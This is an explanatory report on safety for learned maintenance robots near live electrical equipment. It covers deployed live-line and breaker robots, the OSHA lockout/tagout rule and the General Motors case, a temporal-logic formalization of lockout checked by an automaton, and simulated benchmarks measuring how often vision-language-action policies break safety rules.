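# Specifying and verifying safe behavior for learned robot policies in hazardous maintenance work

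## What are learned maintenance robots, and what hazardous work do they do today?

A learned maintenance robot inspects, operates or repairs equipment, and its movements come at least partly from a function trained on data rather than from engineers programming each motion. Engineers record people doing the job, or let the robot practise in simulation, then train a neural network to turn camera images and other sensor readings into the next movement. Electricity companies are early buyers because much of their maintenance takes place beside equipment that can kill. Most robots publicly described as working on live equipment still need a person to steer them or confirm their steps, and their makers seldom say how much of the motion is learned.

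### Hazards and injury figures

Maintenance is hazardous when the equipment holds enough energy to injure the person working on it. In an electric shock, current passes through the body. An arc flash is an explosive electrical discharge through the air between conductors, and it can burn a worker who isn't touching anything. In an unexpected start-up, a person or an automatic control restarts a machine while someone has a hand inside it. Stored energy remains after the switch is off, in a charged capacitor, a compressed spring or a pressurized pipe. The usual defence is lockout/tagout, in which workers isolate the machine from every energy source, lock and label the isolation points, and check that no energy remains. When a utility wants to keep its customers supplied, crews instead do live work, on or near energized conductors.

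Electricity killed 130 workers in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries by event or exposure*. Direct exposure killed 61 of them, and indirect exposure, where the current reaches the worker through something like a ladder or a wet surface, killed 56. Electric arcs killed seven. Another 44 workers died during maintenance, cleaning or testing from machinery that was already running or started unexpectedly. Falls to a lower level, a risk for line crews because they work at height, killed 666 people across all kinds of work.

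Vendors sometimes quote far larger numbers. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, writes in a case study on arc flash that one to two deaths occur daily in North America, but gives no source. That would be 365 to 730 deaths a year, roughly three to six times the US count for electrical deaths of every kind.

Many more workers survive their injuries. ESFI, a US electrical safety foundation, counts 5,180 electrical injuries that kept people off work in 2023 and 2024, based on the Bureau's data. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, estimated that compliance with its lockout standard prevented 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year, and that about 3 million workers were at greatest risk. Those estimates come from an archived page and are now old. The same page cites a United Auto Workers study that attributed 83 of 414 deaths among the union's members between 1973 and 1995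 to inadequate control of hazardous energy. The danger persists. MSHA's *July 26, 2025 Fatality*, an alert from the US mine safety regulator, describes an electrician who died after touching one phase of a 13,200-volt source. The regulator's first recommendation was to lock out, tag out and try out equipment before work.

Robots that take over lineworkers' jobs can prevent only some workplace electrical deaths. In ESFI's breakdown, contact with overhead power lines causes 42.8% of these deaths and work on energized parts only 4.1%. Tree trimmers and laborers are among the occupations with the most deaths, and a robot doing a lineworker's job would not protect them. The breakdown does not separate line crews from other people who touched a line, so it cannot be used to estimate how many deaths a live-line robot might prevent.

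### How a robot learns a policy

A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action. In a learned policy, that rule is a function, a = π(o; θ), where o is what the robot senses (images, joint angles, contact forces), a is its next movement, and θ is a long list of numbers called parameters. The robot evaluates the function many times a second, and each action changes what it senses next. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this execution cycle from training. New observations can change the robot's next action, but only training changes θ.

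Imitation learning sets the policy's parameters θ from demonstrations. People usually produce these by teleoperation, directly controlling the robot's movements from a distance. Each recorded moment pairs an observation oᵢ with the action aᵢ that the person took. In the simplest version, training adjusts θ to minimize the average of ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖² over all the pairs. This average doesn't account for voltage or injury, so a two-centimeter error toward a live conductor counts the same as one away from it.

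In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a score instead of demonstrations. It tries actions and receives a reward rₜ at each step t, and training adjusts θ to increase the expected total reward, usually the sum of γᵗrₜ, where γ is slightly below one so that later rewards count less. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt on real equipment can damage an object or leave the robot somewhere it cannot continue from. Developers therefore do much of this training in simulation, but errors in the simulator carry over into the policy. Wu Xiaodong, who directs an embodied AI laboratory at Huawei Cloud, told Li (2026), in *Huawei Brings ‘Seres Model’ to Embodied AI With Yijiahe Partnership*, that simulated environments still differ significantly from real conditions and that good training data remain scarce.

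A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "open the left cabinet". Developers typically start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. The training on images and text gives the model a broad ability to recognize objects it has never handled, but not the physical skill to handle them. In the survey's example, recognizing a new cup does not determine how to grip it.

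An engineer can review a conventional robot program by reading it. If the arm must stop when a voltage detector lights up, a reviewer can find the line of code that stops it and test that line. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which are the same for a safe policy as for a dangerous one. The two policies differ in their parameters, θ, which can number in the billions in a VLA, and no single parameter corresponds to "stop". Watching the robot shows how it behaves only in the situations observed. Even a recorded failure can be hard to explain. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing its object. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and the cause can't be determined from the record of the miss.

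Engineers deal with this in three main ways. Safe reinforcement learning assigns a penalty to unsafe events during training and keeps the expected penalty under a limit. A runtime shield checks each action the policy chooses and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the motors. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically, usually by computer, that the system meets a precise safety requirement for every input in a stated range.

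### Robots at work on live lines

Most substation robots only inspect equipment. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, cite a 2020 industry brochure that counted more than 1,000 outdoor patrol robots in full operation worldwide and found that machines that physically act on equipment were less common. In one of their examples of such machines, a robot autonomously hung and removed grounding rods in 19 of 20 trials. Another robot used a trained network to perceive the buttons and knobs of switchgear. A trained perception network is not itself a learned policy, because it can locate a button while ordinary software controls the movement. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset moves the arms of their own humanoid, which involves no training by demonstration or trial and error.

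Unlike patrol robots, live-line robots physically work on energized power lines, and they predate the current interest in learning. Trials began in Japan and the United States in the 1980s. In several early systems, the operator controlled the robot's arm from a truck's bucket near the line. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) traces this history and presents a newer robot for live 10-kilovolt lines whose operator stays on the ground. The operator's hand movements set one target position, r_h, and software sets another, r_r, on a straight line to a point located by the cameras and laser scanner. The arm moves to the weighted average r = (1 − α)r_r + αr_h, with α fixed in advance. No part of this rule is learned. The design keeps a person involved because, according to the paper, outdoor light and shiny wires spoil depth measurements,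 wind shifts the line by centimeters, and a fully autonomous robot would fail the task.

Yijiahe, a Nanjing robot maker, has the largest reported record of live-line work. Its first model, the Z100, released in 2019, and the Z200, released in 2023, have completed more than 80,000 tasks in 19 Chinese provinces and municipalities, according to Gasgoo's *YIJIAHE, Huawei Cloud Launch Z200Pro Live-Line Distribution Network Robot* (2026). The total does not separate tasks that a person steered from tasks the robot carried out itself, and it comes without a count of failures or interventions, so readers cannot tell from it how often something dangerous happened. Yijiahe advertises the Z200 for "Autonomous Modeling and Motion Planning". A motion planner ordinarily computes a path from a measured model of the scene, using rules that an engineer can inspect, and the company's product page does not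 mention a learned policy.

Its successor, the Z200Pro, may be different. Yijiahe and Huawei Cloud presented it on September 18, 2026 as a robot that finds connection points and plans its own trajectories, with remote collaboration and a data loop that uses reinforcement learning. Gasgoo reports test times of under 30 minutes a task, but does not explain whether the reinforcement learning changes the arm's movements or only how the system assigns and orders tasks. The outlet also does not report where the crew stands.

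Accounts of individual jobs explain what the operators did more clearly than what the software did. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) describes a robot installing grounding rings on a live 10-kilovolt line near Tianshui in January 2026. An operator controlled it remotely while the crew watched by video from the ground. The job took 25 minutes, compared with the usual 60 by hand. ChinaNews' *First Use of Live-line Work Robots in High-Altitude Areas* (2026) reports that at a similar job in Gannan, at an altitude of nearly 3,000 meters, operators used a handheld remote control to work both the bucket truck and the robot from a safe area on the ground. Neither outlet says which of the arm's movements ran as a fixed sequence once commanded.

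Some power-line robots still work with a person beside them. The China Electrotechnical Society's draft work rules for robots on 0.4-kilovolt lines, *0.4kV 配网带电作业机器人作业规范*, distinguish an "autonomous" robot from a "collaborative" one. The autonomous type needs a crew of two, both on the ground, one of whom operates the robot, monitors it and confirms its steps. The collaborative type needs three, including an electrician in insulating clothing who rides in the bucket beside the robot, confirms where it should strip the wire and threads the connecting wire into the clamp with an insulated rod. Nobody may stand beneath either type. If an autonomous robot suddenly loses power and stops while attached to the line, a worker goes up in a second bucket truck, or climbs the pole, and frees it with an insulated rod. The rescue therefore exposes a worker to the hazard that the robot removed from the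 normal job, when the equipment is already in an abnormal state.

### Robots at breakers

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, used Spot to work on a 600-volt circuit breaker whose electrical protection was faulty. The crew had to open (trip) the breaker, then use a rotating tool to wind it off its connections (rack it out). Staff considered the task too hazardous for a person, and the alternative was a larger outage that might have taken months to arrange. They first practised on a similar breaker in a training laboratory. According to Boston Dynamics's published account, operators manually controlled Spot's arm, and a built-in function turned the tool. A colleague in a full bomb suit still had to run in and put the socket in place.

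Boston Dynamics then automated the procedure in a laboratory test. Spot tripped the breaker, placed the tool and started the racking with no one nearby, while a person gave high-level commands from a distance. The company does not say whether the robot followed a scripted sequence or a learned policy. The utility's project manager discussed what would be simpler if the utility deployed the tool again, and The Robot Report described the work as testing. The public evidence therefore supports one partly manual field job and a later automated demonstration.

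Similar machines have begun to appear at data center construction sites, where crews energize large circuits for the first time. HardHat Robotics of California makes one called Sparky, which flips breakers while an electrician directs it from a distance. The electrician still checks conditions and makes the decisions, according to *Robots at the Breaker Panel Are Tackling Arc Flash Head-on* (Christman, 2026), an article for electrical contractors. The article does not report how many operations Sparky has performed, how far the operator is from the panel, or whether Sparky performs any movement on its own.

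### The planned expansion

State Grid, which runs the power network in most of China, reportedly plans to buy far more robots than any of these projects involve. Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, a report for the news outlet Jiemian, cites unnamed people familiar with a plan to buy about 8,500 machines in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (roughly US$1 billion). The plan covers 5,000 four-legged inspection robots, 500 humanoids for live-line work, budgeted at about 5 million yuan each, and 3,000 two-armed robots. Reports differ on what the two-armed robots are for. Li says they would handle equipment and respond to faults, while 林 (2026), in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远*, written for the business outlet Yicai, calls them inspection robots. About 40% of the machines would act on equipment if Li is right, compared with about 6% if 林 is. Neither report says how many robots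 have been delivered, how the humanoids will be controlled, or how far away people will stand.

Industry sources told 林 (2026), in *机器人投入电力现场*, that power robots were still in small trials in November 2026 and that use at scale was some years away. In the same report, Liang Shouyu, who heads AI research at the digital subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid, the country's second grid operator, said that many demonstrations use preprogrammed motions. His company had just held a practical contest for 15 teams selected from 93. 林 (2026), in *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*, lists its three tasks as substation inspection, an emergency power-off and the voltage test before a meter replacement. Many teams failed to open a cabinet door. Liang blamed weak decision-making over long tasks. He said the voltage test was also difficult because the robot must pick the right detector from several tools and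 hold its tip on a small contact point.

Liang argued that once hundreds or thousands of robots are online, operators cannot rescue each one remotely, and that robots at unstaffed substations will have to recover from falls and avoid touching live equipment by themselves. This is the strongest reason to examine learned policies now, while people still supervise nearly every job.

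## What does a lockout procedure require, and can it be written as a rule a machine can check?

A lockout procedure mainly requires workers to follow a set order. They must isolate and lock a machine before they test it, and test it before they touch it. Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and a computer can then check each step of a job against them. The check is reliable only if the computer has accurate information about the equipment, and the law still makes a person responsible for the result.

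### The sequence of steps

The US rule is OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, which the agency issued in 1989 and numbers 29 CFR 1910.147. It covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could injure employees by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. Most of the robots described so far would fall outside it even if they all worked in the United States, because it excludes construction work and the generation, transmission and distribution equipment that utilities control. Another part of OSHA's standards covers electrical hazards from work on or near the wiring of ordinary premises. The lockout rule is still the natural text to formalize, since it fixes the steps and their order:

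1. Before anyone turns the machine off, the authorized employee (the person who will lock it out and service it) must know what kinds of energy it holds, how much, and how to control them.
2. Workers shut the machine down in an orderly way, so that stopping it doesn't create a new hazard.
3. They operate every device needed to isolate the machine from its energy sources.
4. Authorized employees attach a lock to each of those devices, holding it in the safe or off position.
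5. They release or restrain stored energy. If it could build up again, they keep checking until the work is finished or the possibility has gone.
6. The authorized employee verifies that the machine is isolated and de-energized.
7. The work begins. If the crew has to power the machine briefly to test or position it, they clear away tools and people, remove the locks, energize it, and then go through the whole isolation sequence again.
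8. To restore the machine, they inspect the area, make sure that everyone is clear, remove the locks and notify the employees affected before it starts.

An isolating device, such as a manually operated circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a pipeline valve, must physically block the energy. Push buttons and other control circuits do not qualify. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), a request for public comment on updating the rule, explains that the agency rejected them in 1989 because a component might fail, a program might contain an error, or a power surge or magnetic field might interfere. A robot that sends a "stop" command over a network therefore has not isolated the machine's energy. A tag is weaker than a lock, because it only warns people not to operate the device. Employers may use tags alone where a device cannot take a lock, or where they can show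 that tags protect employees equally well.

The rule does not prescribe how to verify isolation. In one case, OSHA accepted trying to start the machine as a sufficient check. A failed start shows that the motor has no working supply, but a second supply could still feed a heater or the control wiring in the same cabinet. A voltage test at the conductors is more informative for a robot that will touch them.

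### Personal locks

Only the authorized employees doing the maintenance may lock out the machine, and each lock must identify the employee who applied it. That employee must normally remove it too. If the employee is unavailable, the employer may have someone else remove the lock under a documented procedure. The employer must first verify that the employee has left the facility and make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and must ensure that they know about the removal before they resume work there.

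When a crew services a machine together, one authorized employee takes primary responsibility for a set number of workers and must be able to find out which of them are exposed. Each authorized worker attaches a personal lock to a shared device, often a box holding the keys to the isolation points, and removes the lock when they stop work. The box stays shut until the last lock comes off. The employer also needs a procedure for handing over protection at a shift change. Authorized employees must have the opportunity to verify the isolation themselves, a requirement covered by a letter in OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation* index.

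### What the rule means for a robot

The lockout rule protects employees and gives duties to them and their employers. How it applies to a robot depends on what the robot is doing.

Suppose first that the robot carries out the isolation. Read literally, the rule allows a robot to turn the disconnect switch, because it doesn't specify who must do so. But authorized employees must attach the locks and verify the result, and OSHA defines an authorized employee as "a person". The 1989 text doesn't settle whether an employee may do those steps through a robot, either by remote control or with a learned policy. A technician who places a lock with a remotely controlled arm could argue that the arm is only a tool, like a long-handled wrench, but that argument is much weaker if a learned policy chooses where to put the lock and determines whether the detector reads zero.

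A robot may instead work on equipment that other people have locked. The rule applies only where employees could be harmed, so it doesn't cover a robot working alone inside a machine with everybody out of range. If the robot gets stuck and a worker has to go in to free it, the worker needs the full procedure. Before restoring power, the crew has to check that people are clear and that nonessential items are out of the machine, and a robot would presumably count as an item. But the robot has no personal lock on the box, so the last worker could remove the last lock while its arm is still inside. An employer could prevent this by giving the robot's operator a lock that stays on until the arm is out.

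The rule is clearest when the robot itself needs servicing. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older guidance chapter on fixed industrial robots, directs employers to follow the lockout standards when they service one. It cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, repair, setup or similar work rather than normal operation. A fatality report from Michigan State University describes a worker who entered a robot cell without putting his lock on the gate's interlock key. A transfer robot activated while he was kneeling inside and killed him. Coworkers found the gate closed, the key inserted and the cell in automatic mode.

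A mobile maintenance robot carries its own energy source, so opening a switch on the wall doesn't isolate it. The robot needs a battery disconnect that accepts a lock, and the crew must lower or block a raised arm before working under it.

### The General Motors case

OSHA and the courts have disagreed about whether a fenced robot needs lockout. OSHA's *Case Study 2*, a training exercise, describes a car-parts plant where robots greased suspension parts inside cages. Opening a cage's gate triggered an electrical interlock that turned the robots off but left their energy sources connected. A worker went in to free a jammed robot arm and tripped a light-beam sensor, which made the robot arm cycle. It struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease.

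The employer argued that nobody could restart the robot without closing the gate and pressing several buttons, so anyone inside would have plenty of warning. OSHA considered the gate part of the control circuit, which did not de-energize the robot and could not replace a lock. The agency also rejected the objection that cutting the power would erase the robot's memory, since the employer could rewire the robot or reload its program from another computer.

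The Sixth Circuit ruled for the employer in *Reich v. General Motors Corporation* (1996), and its decision depended on how the court read the word "unexpected" in the rule's scope. Restarting any of the three machines in the case took eight to twelve steps, and signals or nearby coworkers would have alerted the person inside. The judges held that a start-up is not unexpected if the worker has enough warning to get clear, so the rule didn't apply. They relied on factual findings that the government no longer disputed, and they did not discuss the grease injury. That injury is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machines always gave warning, because the worker tripped the sensor and this directly caused the arm to move.

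The decision is of little help to an employer whose robot runs a learned policy. Such a robot can start moving because its camera image has changed, with no one at a control panel. Engineers would have to add the delay and the alarm that the General Motors defence depended on, and make sure the policy couldn't bypass them.

### OSHA's review of the rule

In 2016 OSHA proposed to delete "unexpected" from the rule. EHS Today's *What's On the Horizon for OSHA's Lockout Standard?* reports that the proposal met overwhelming opposition, and that in 2019 the agency did not finalize it but still maintained that the General Motors decisions were wrong about the word's meaning.

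OSHA has also considered whether control circuits could replace physical isolation. In 2016 it granted a variance, or exception to the rule, to a Nucor steel mill that used a "trapped key". Only the employee holding the key could restart the machine, and monitored relays put the system in a safe state if a part failed. The agency examined whether workers kept personal control, could verify the isolation, and could identify everyone exposed before a restart. According to OSHA's index, the agency granted another variance to the manufacturer Gestamp in 2021 and revoked Nucor's in 2023. In its 2019 request for comment, OSHA asked what tools exist to ensure that a robot's software is operating safely, and whether the lockout rule should cover this.

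OSHA planned to propose a change to its lockout/tagout rule in November 2026, but no proposal appears to have come out by early December. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the change would probably allow some computer-based controls. The official entry, which SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* reproduces, classifies the change as deregulatory and lists its risks, costs and benefits as "under development".

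3E's *LOTO 4.0*, a trade article on the plan, reports that Melissa Peters, a lawyer who used to work for California's workplace safety regulator, told a House subcommittee that laser scanners and monitored stops can often make a machine safe faster and more reliably than a worker following manual steps. She added that slow lockout procedures tempt workers to take shortcuts on small jobs. In the same article, Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has handled hundreds of fatality investigations, also wants an update, but she describes an electrician who nearly died under a computer-based lockout. A contractor and the host company had misunderstood each other about the shutdown procedure, and when a crew powered down a computer system, equipment that workers believed was isolated came back on.

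If OSHA accepts computer-based controls, a robot could isolate a machine by sending a command and reading back its status, which is far easier than turning a switch and fitting a padlock. But "isolated" would then mean that a control system reports the machine as isolated. In Abrams's example, people mistakenly believed that the equipment was isolated.

### Writing the procedure in temporal logic

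Temporal logic adds time to ordinary true-or-false statements. A computer records a job as a trace, which is a sequence of steps, and at each step a basic statement such as "the robot is touching the wiring" is either true or false. Linear temporal logic, a widely used version, combines these statements with operators. Four are enough here:

- G p means that p is true at every step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
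- p W q, read "p weak-until q", means that p stays true until q becomes true. If q never does, p must stay true forever.
- p S q, read "p since q", means that q was true at some step up to now, and p has been true at every step after it.

The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "implies".

The obvious first attempt at a lockout rule is "never touch before the test for voltage":

¬contact W dead

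This rule is too weak because after one successful test it permits every later contact, even if somebody has closed the breaker in the meantime. The permission has to lapse when the isolation changes, which the "since" operator can express.

Let L be the list of the machine's energy sources. For each source i, isolatedᵢ means that its isolation point is in the off position, and lockedᵢ means that a lock holds it there. The statement changedᵢ is true at any step where someone moves that point or removes or attaches its lock. The statement deadᵢ is true at a step where a test of source i reads zero and nothing at its isolation point is changing. The main rule is then:

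G ( contact → for every i in L: isolatedᵢ ∧ lockedᵢ ∧ (¬changedᵢ S deadᵢ) )

The formula requires that whenever the robot touches the equipment, every listed source is isolated and locked, and has tested dead with no change at its isolation point since the test. It needs no separate rule to enforce locking before testing, because if the point is off and locked now and nothing has changed since the test, it was already off and locked during the test.

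A computer needs to remember very little to check this. For each source it stores one value, vᵢ, which records whether there is a valid test. The value starts as false, and at each step t the computer updates it:

vᵢ(t) = deadᵢ(t) ∨ ( ¬changedᵢ(t) ∧ vᵢ(t−1) )

A machine with twenty energy sources needs twenty such values. The resulting checker is a small automaton, a device that has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads one step at a time.

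The rule on lock removal takes a similar form, G(removeₖ → ownerₖ ∨ exceptionₖ). Whoever removes lock k must be its owner, or the employer must have met the conditions for removing it in the owner's absence. One of those conditions is that the owner learns of the removal before returning to work, so ¬resumeₖ W informedₖ must hold after such a removal. Restoring power requires G(energize → clear ∧ unlocked), where "unlocked" means that no personal locks remain on the group's box. A capacitor that can recharge needs a recent test. Plain temporal logic can't measure elapsed time, but an extension called metric temporal logic can require a zero reading within, for instance, the last 60 seconds.

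A robot that never moves satisfies every one of these rules. To require it to finish the job, an engineer would add F done ("eventually done"). No finite record can show that the robot has broken this rule, because it might still finish later, so in practice the rule needs a deadline.

### A job with a missed supply

Suppose a robot has to replace a part in a pump's control cabinet. Supply A feeds the motor, and supply B, which comes from a different panel, feeds the control wiring. The list L contains both, but the electrician at first isolates only A. In the table, "ready" means that the supply is isolated and locked, and "valid test" is the stored value v. The checker examines each contact the robot's policy commands before the robot's motors carry it out.

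| Step | Event | A ready | A valid test | B ready | B valid test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electrician opens and locks A | yes | no | no | no | |
| 2 | Test at A's terminals reads zero | yes | yes | no | no | |
| 3 | Policy commands contact | yes | yes | no | no | Blocked: B is still connected |
| 4 | Electrician opens and locks B | yes | yes | yes | no | |
| 5 | Test at B's terminals reads zero | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
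| 6 | Crew unlocks and closes A to check the motor | no | no | yes | yes | |
| 7 | Electrician reopens and locks A | yes | no | yes | yes | |
| 8 | Policy commands contact | yes | no | yes | yes | Blocked: A's test has lapsed |
| 9 | Test at A's terminals reads zero | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| 10 | Policy commands contact | yes | yes | yes | yes | Allowed |

The weaker rule, ¬contact W dead, would have allowed contact at step 3, when the control wiring was live, and at step 8, before anyone had confirmed that reopening A's switch had disconnected the motor.

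If the drawings didn't show B, it would be missing from the list. The program would then check only A, detect no violation at step 3 and allow the robot to touch live wiring. The formula would be satisfied even though anyone standing next to the cabinet would be unprotected.

An engineer can reduce this weakness by requiring a test of each conductor instead of each source, so that the robot may touch a conductor only if that conductor has tested dead. A test at B's wires would then find the voltage whether or not B was on the list. It would still miss an unlisted supply, such as a standby generator, that was off during the test and came on afterwards, because nobody is watching its isolation point.

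### What the formulas leave out

If the checker works perfectly, the robot can still touch a live part if one of four things goes wrong: a test falsely reads zero (event R), the list lacks a source (M), a change at an isolation point goes unreported (C), or the software fails to recognize a contact as a contact (K). The probability of live contact is therefore at most

P(R) + P(M) + P(C) + P(K)

The logic makes it unnecessary to add a fifth term for a robot that had correct information but took the steps in the wrong order. It does not reduce any of these four terms.

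False zero readings are a particular concern with robots. A detector with a flat battery gives the same reading as a dead circuit, which is why electricians try it on a known live source before and after the test. In the Chinese power-robot contest described earlier, robots had difficulty picking the right detector and holding its tip on a small contact point. If the tip misses the contact, the detector also reads zero, so the robot's most likely mistake produces the reading that permits it to proceed. A better definition of deadᵢ would require a successful check of the detector before and after the test, and separate evidence, perhaps from a force sensor or a second camera, that the tip was on the metal.

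The list of energy sources comes from the employer's paperwork. The rule requires a written procedure for each machine unless eight conditions hold, including a single, easily identified energy source and no dangerous stored energy. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026), missing paperwork accounts for more than 70% of lockout violations, well ahead of missing locks. The figure doesn't measure how often an existing list omits a source, but it does mean that a robot's developer cannot assume every site has a usable list. The robot may also meet unexpected conditions on site other than undocumented energy sources.

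Responsibility is harder to formalize. The rule requires the authorized employee to know the hazards and verify the isolation, but a formula can record only that a confirmation was entered. The entry "verified by employee 12" could mean that employee 12 tested the circuit or merely pressed a button without looking. A worker about to reach into the robot's work area should therefore be able to repeat the test, as crew members can under group lockout.

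### Enforcing such rules on a robot's plan

Researchers have used temporal logic to restrict robots whose plans come from a language model. An early example is *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), which describes a checker that sits between the model and the robot. A person states the rules in English, a language model translates each into temporal logic, and an expert checks the translations. The software joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. When the planning model proposes an action, the system determines what the action would make true and uses the automaton to check whether that would break a rule. If it would, the system blocks the action, explains the violation to the model and prompts it for another action.

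One of their household rules is "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book", which becomes ¬grabbed(book) W on(coffee machine). It has the same form and the same weakness as the first lockout attempt above, although the weakness hardly matters in this household task, where turning the machine off again doesn't withdraw permission to pick up the book.

The team tested the checker on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each, using a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the planner. The first set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the second also included handling objects. A run counted as safe if it broke no rule.

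| Planner | Safe runs, rooms | Safe runs, objects | Tasks completed, rooms | Tasks completed, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 38% | 30% | 90% | 94% |
| Told the rules in English | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| With checker, translations unreviewed | 84% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| With checker, translations reviewed by experts | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

On a real Spot robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules, the reviewed checker again kept every run safe, and 98% of runs succeeded. The planner given the rules only in English also completed 98%, but only 34% of its runs were safe, and none were safe with more than five rules. When the researchers assigned tasks that contradicted the rules, the checker stopped the job, while the planners without it tried to continue.

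The 100% is less impressive than it looks because Yang and colleagues assumed that the system always knew the true state of every object, that the reviewed formulas contained no mistakes, and that nothing broke mechanically. Under those assumptions, a correct automaton blocks every violation by construction. The unassisted planners' scores come from a model that is now more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would break the rules.

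The gap between the last two rows is more useful, because it shows how often faulty translation leads to broken rules. Without expert review, 16% of the room runs and 6% of the object runs broke a rule even though the checker was working as designed. Even small differences in meaning can cause trouble. The paper translates one "don't do this before that" instruction with the ordinary "until" operator, which requires the second event to happen eventually, and another with "weak until", which doesn't. For lockout, engineers can avoid much of this risk by writing the formulas once and having electricians and logicians review them. Someone would still need to check the list of sources at every site and confirm that each name on it matches a physical switch.

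The household checker also depends on the robot having a menu of named actions, such as "grab book". It approves each action as a whole but doesn't check the arm's path, so an arm sent to an approved terminal could brush against a live one on the way. Checking a vision-language-action model is harder still, because it outputs small movements many times a second, none of them labeled "touch the terminal". To apply the lockout rule to such a policy, other software has to predict contact from the arm's position and speed, early enough to stop the arm.

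## Do learned policies avoid hazards, and can training make them safer?

Learned policies without added safeguards often break safety rules while completing a task, and they carry out instructions that would have dangerous results. Safe reinforcement learning, which penalizes unsafe events during training, reduced violations by more than 80% in one set of simulated household tasks. But it usually limits the average number of violations, so a policy can stay under that limit and still cause a rare fatal event. Training also doesn't provide a way to stop a dangerous movement once the robot is at work.

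### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

Robot researchers normally score a policy by how often it completes a task. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether policies broke safety rules during the task. They ran 24 unmodified vision-language-action models on two existing sets of simulated tasks, also unmodified: LIBERO, in which an arm moves objects around a tabletop, and RoboCasa-365, in which a mobile robot does kitchen jobs such as turning on a microwave. They then tested each recorded run against up to eight rules. For example, the arm may not press on anything with more than 200 newtons of force, about the weight of a 20-kilogram load. It also may not move a neighboring object by more than 5 millimeters, tilt what it carries by more than 15°, let it slip, overload a joint or hit itself. They waived any rule that a task required breaking, such as the tilt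 limit for a bottle that has to lie in a wine rack.

The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. It shows whether a run satisfies each rule and by what margin. For the force rule, the margin is ρ = min over t of (200 − force(t)), so a peak of 201 newtons gives −1 and a peak of 500 gives −300. A run counts as safe if none of its margins is negative.

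Fifteen of the 18 models tested on the tabletop completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs broke a rule. In the kitchen, 38–56% of each model's successful runs broke a rule, and more capable models were no safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 81.9% of the kitchen tasks and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 only 43.1%, but about half of each model's runs broke a rule.

Nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimeters counts as a violation, so these rates don't measure injuries. The simulator also computes brief impacts imprecisely, but in a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were still unsafe. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every model broke a rule. Either the task requires the forbidden contact or the rule is too strict. A maintenance specification could have the same problem if it forbade all contact with a cabinet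 the robot has to open.

### Policies that look safe because they do little

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 simulated household tasks built around safety rules and more than 23,000 recorded runs. The rules use the same "always" and "weak-until" operators as the lockout formulas, and an automaton checks the rules at every step. Violations include spills, collisions, tipped objects and steps in the wrong order.

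Models with no extra training on these tasks appeared safe in 78–83% of runs, but in many of those runs the robot never touched a task object. Among all runs where it did touch one, it broke a rule 30–54% of the time.

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 8,000 demonstrations that had passed the same automatic checks. One model, π0.5, touched a task object in 41% of runs before fine-tuning and 84% after, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. Multiplying the two figures gives violations in about 22% of all runs before fine-tuning and 18% after. The overall rate fell only slightly because the robot touched task objects in twice as many runs.

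The fine-tuned models completed 7.5–29.8% of runs safely, up from almost none, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not close the remaining gap. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which supplies 19,700 collision-free demonstrations, similarly reports that varied training data made the robot's paths safer but task success stayed low. For a maintenance robot, a count of violations therefore means little without the number of times the robot worked on the equipment.

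### The same movement in a dangerous setting

A movement that is harmless in one place can kill in another. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HazardArena* with pairs of scenes that require nearly the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They wrote 51 scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard, including electrical ones, and used ten pairs in the main test. They fine-tuned four models on the safe versions only.

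As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed the dangerous ones more often, even though their fine-tuning had included no dangerous instructions. The same thing happened on a real robot arm. The models had learned how to insert an object, and nothing in their training depended on what the hole was.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt went, because a robot can fail to complete a hazardous action through clumsiness rather than caution. A run reached the "commit" stage when the gripper or the object it carried got to the critical position, even if the robot then dropped the object. If they had counted only completed hazards, they would have classed a run that ended in such a drop as safe.

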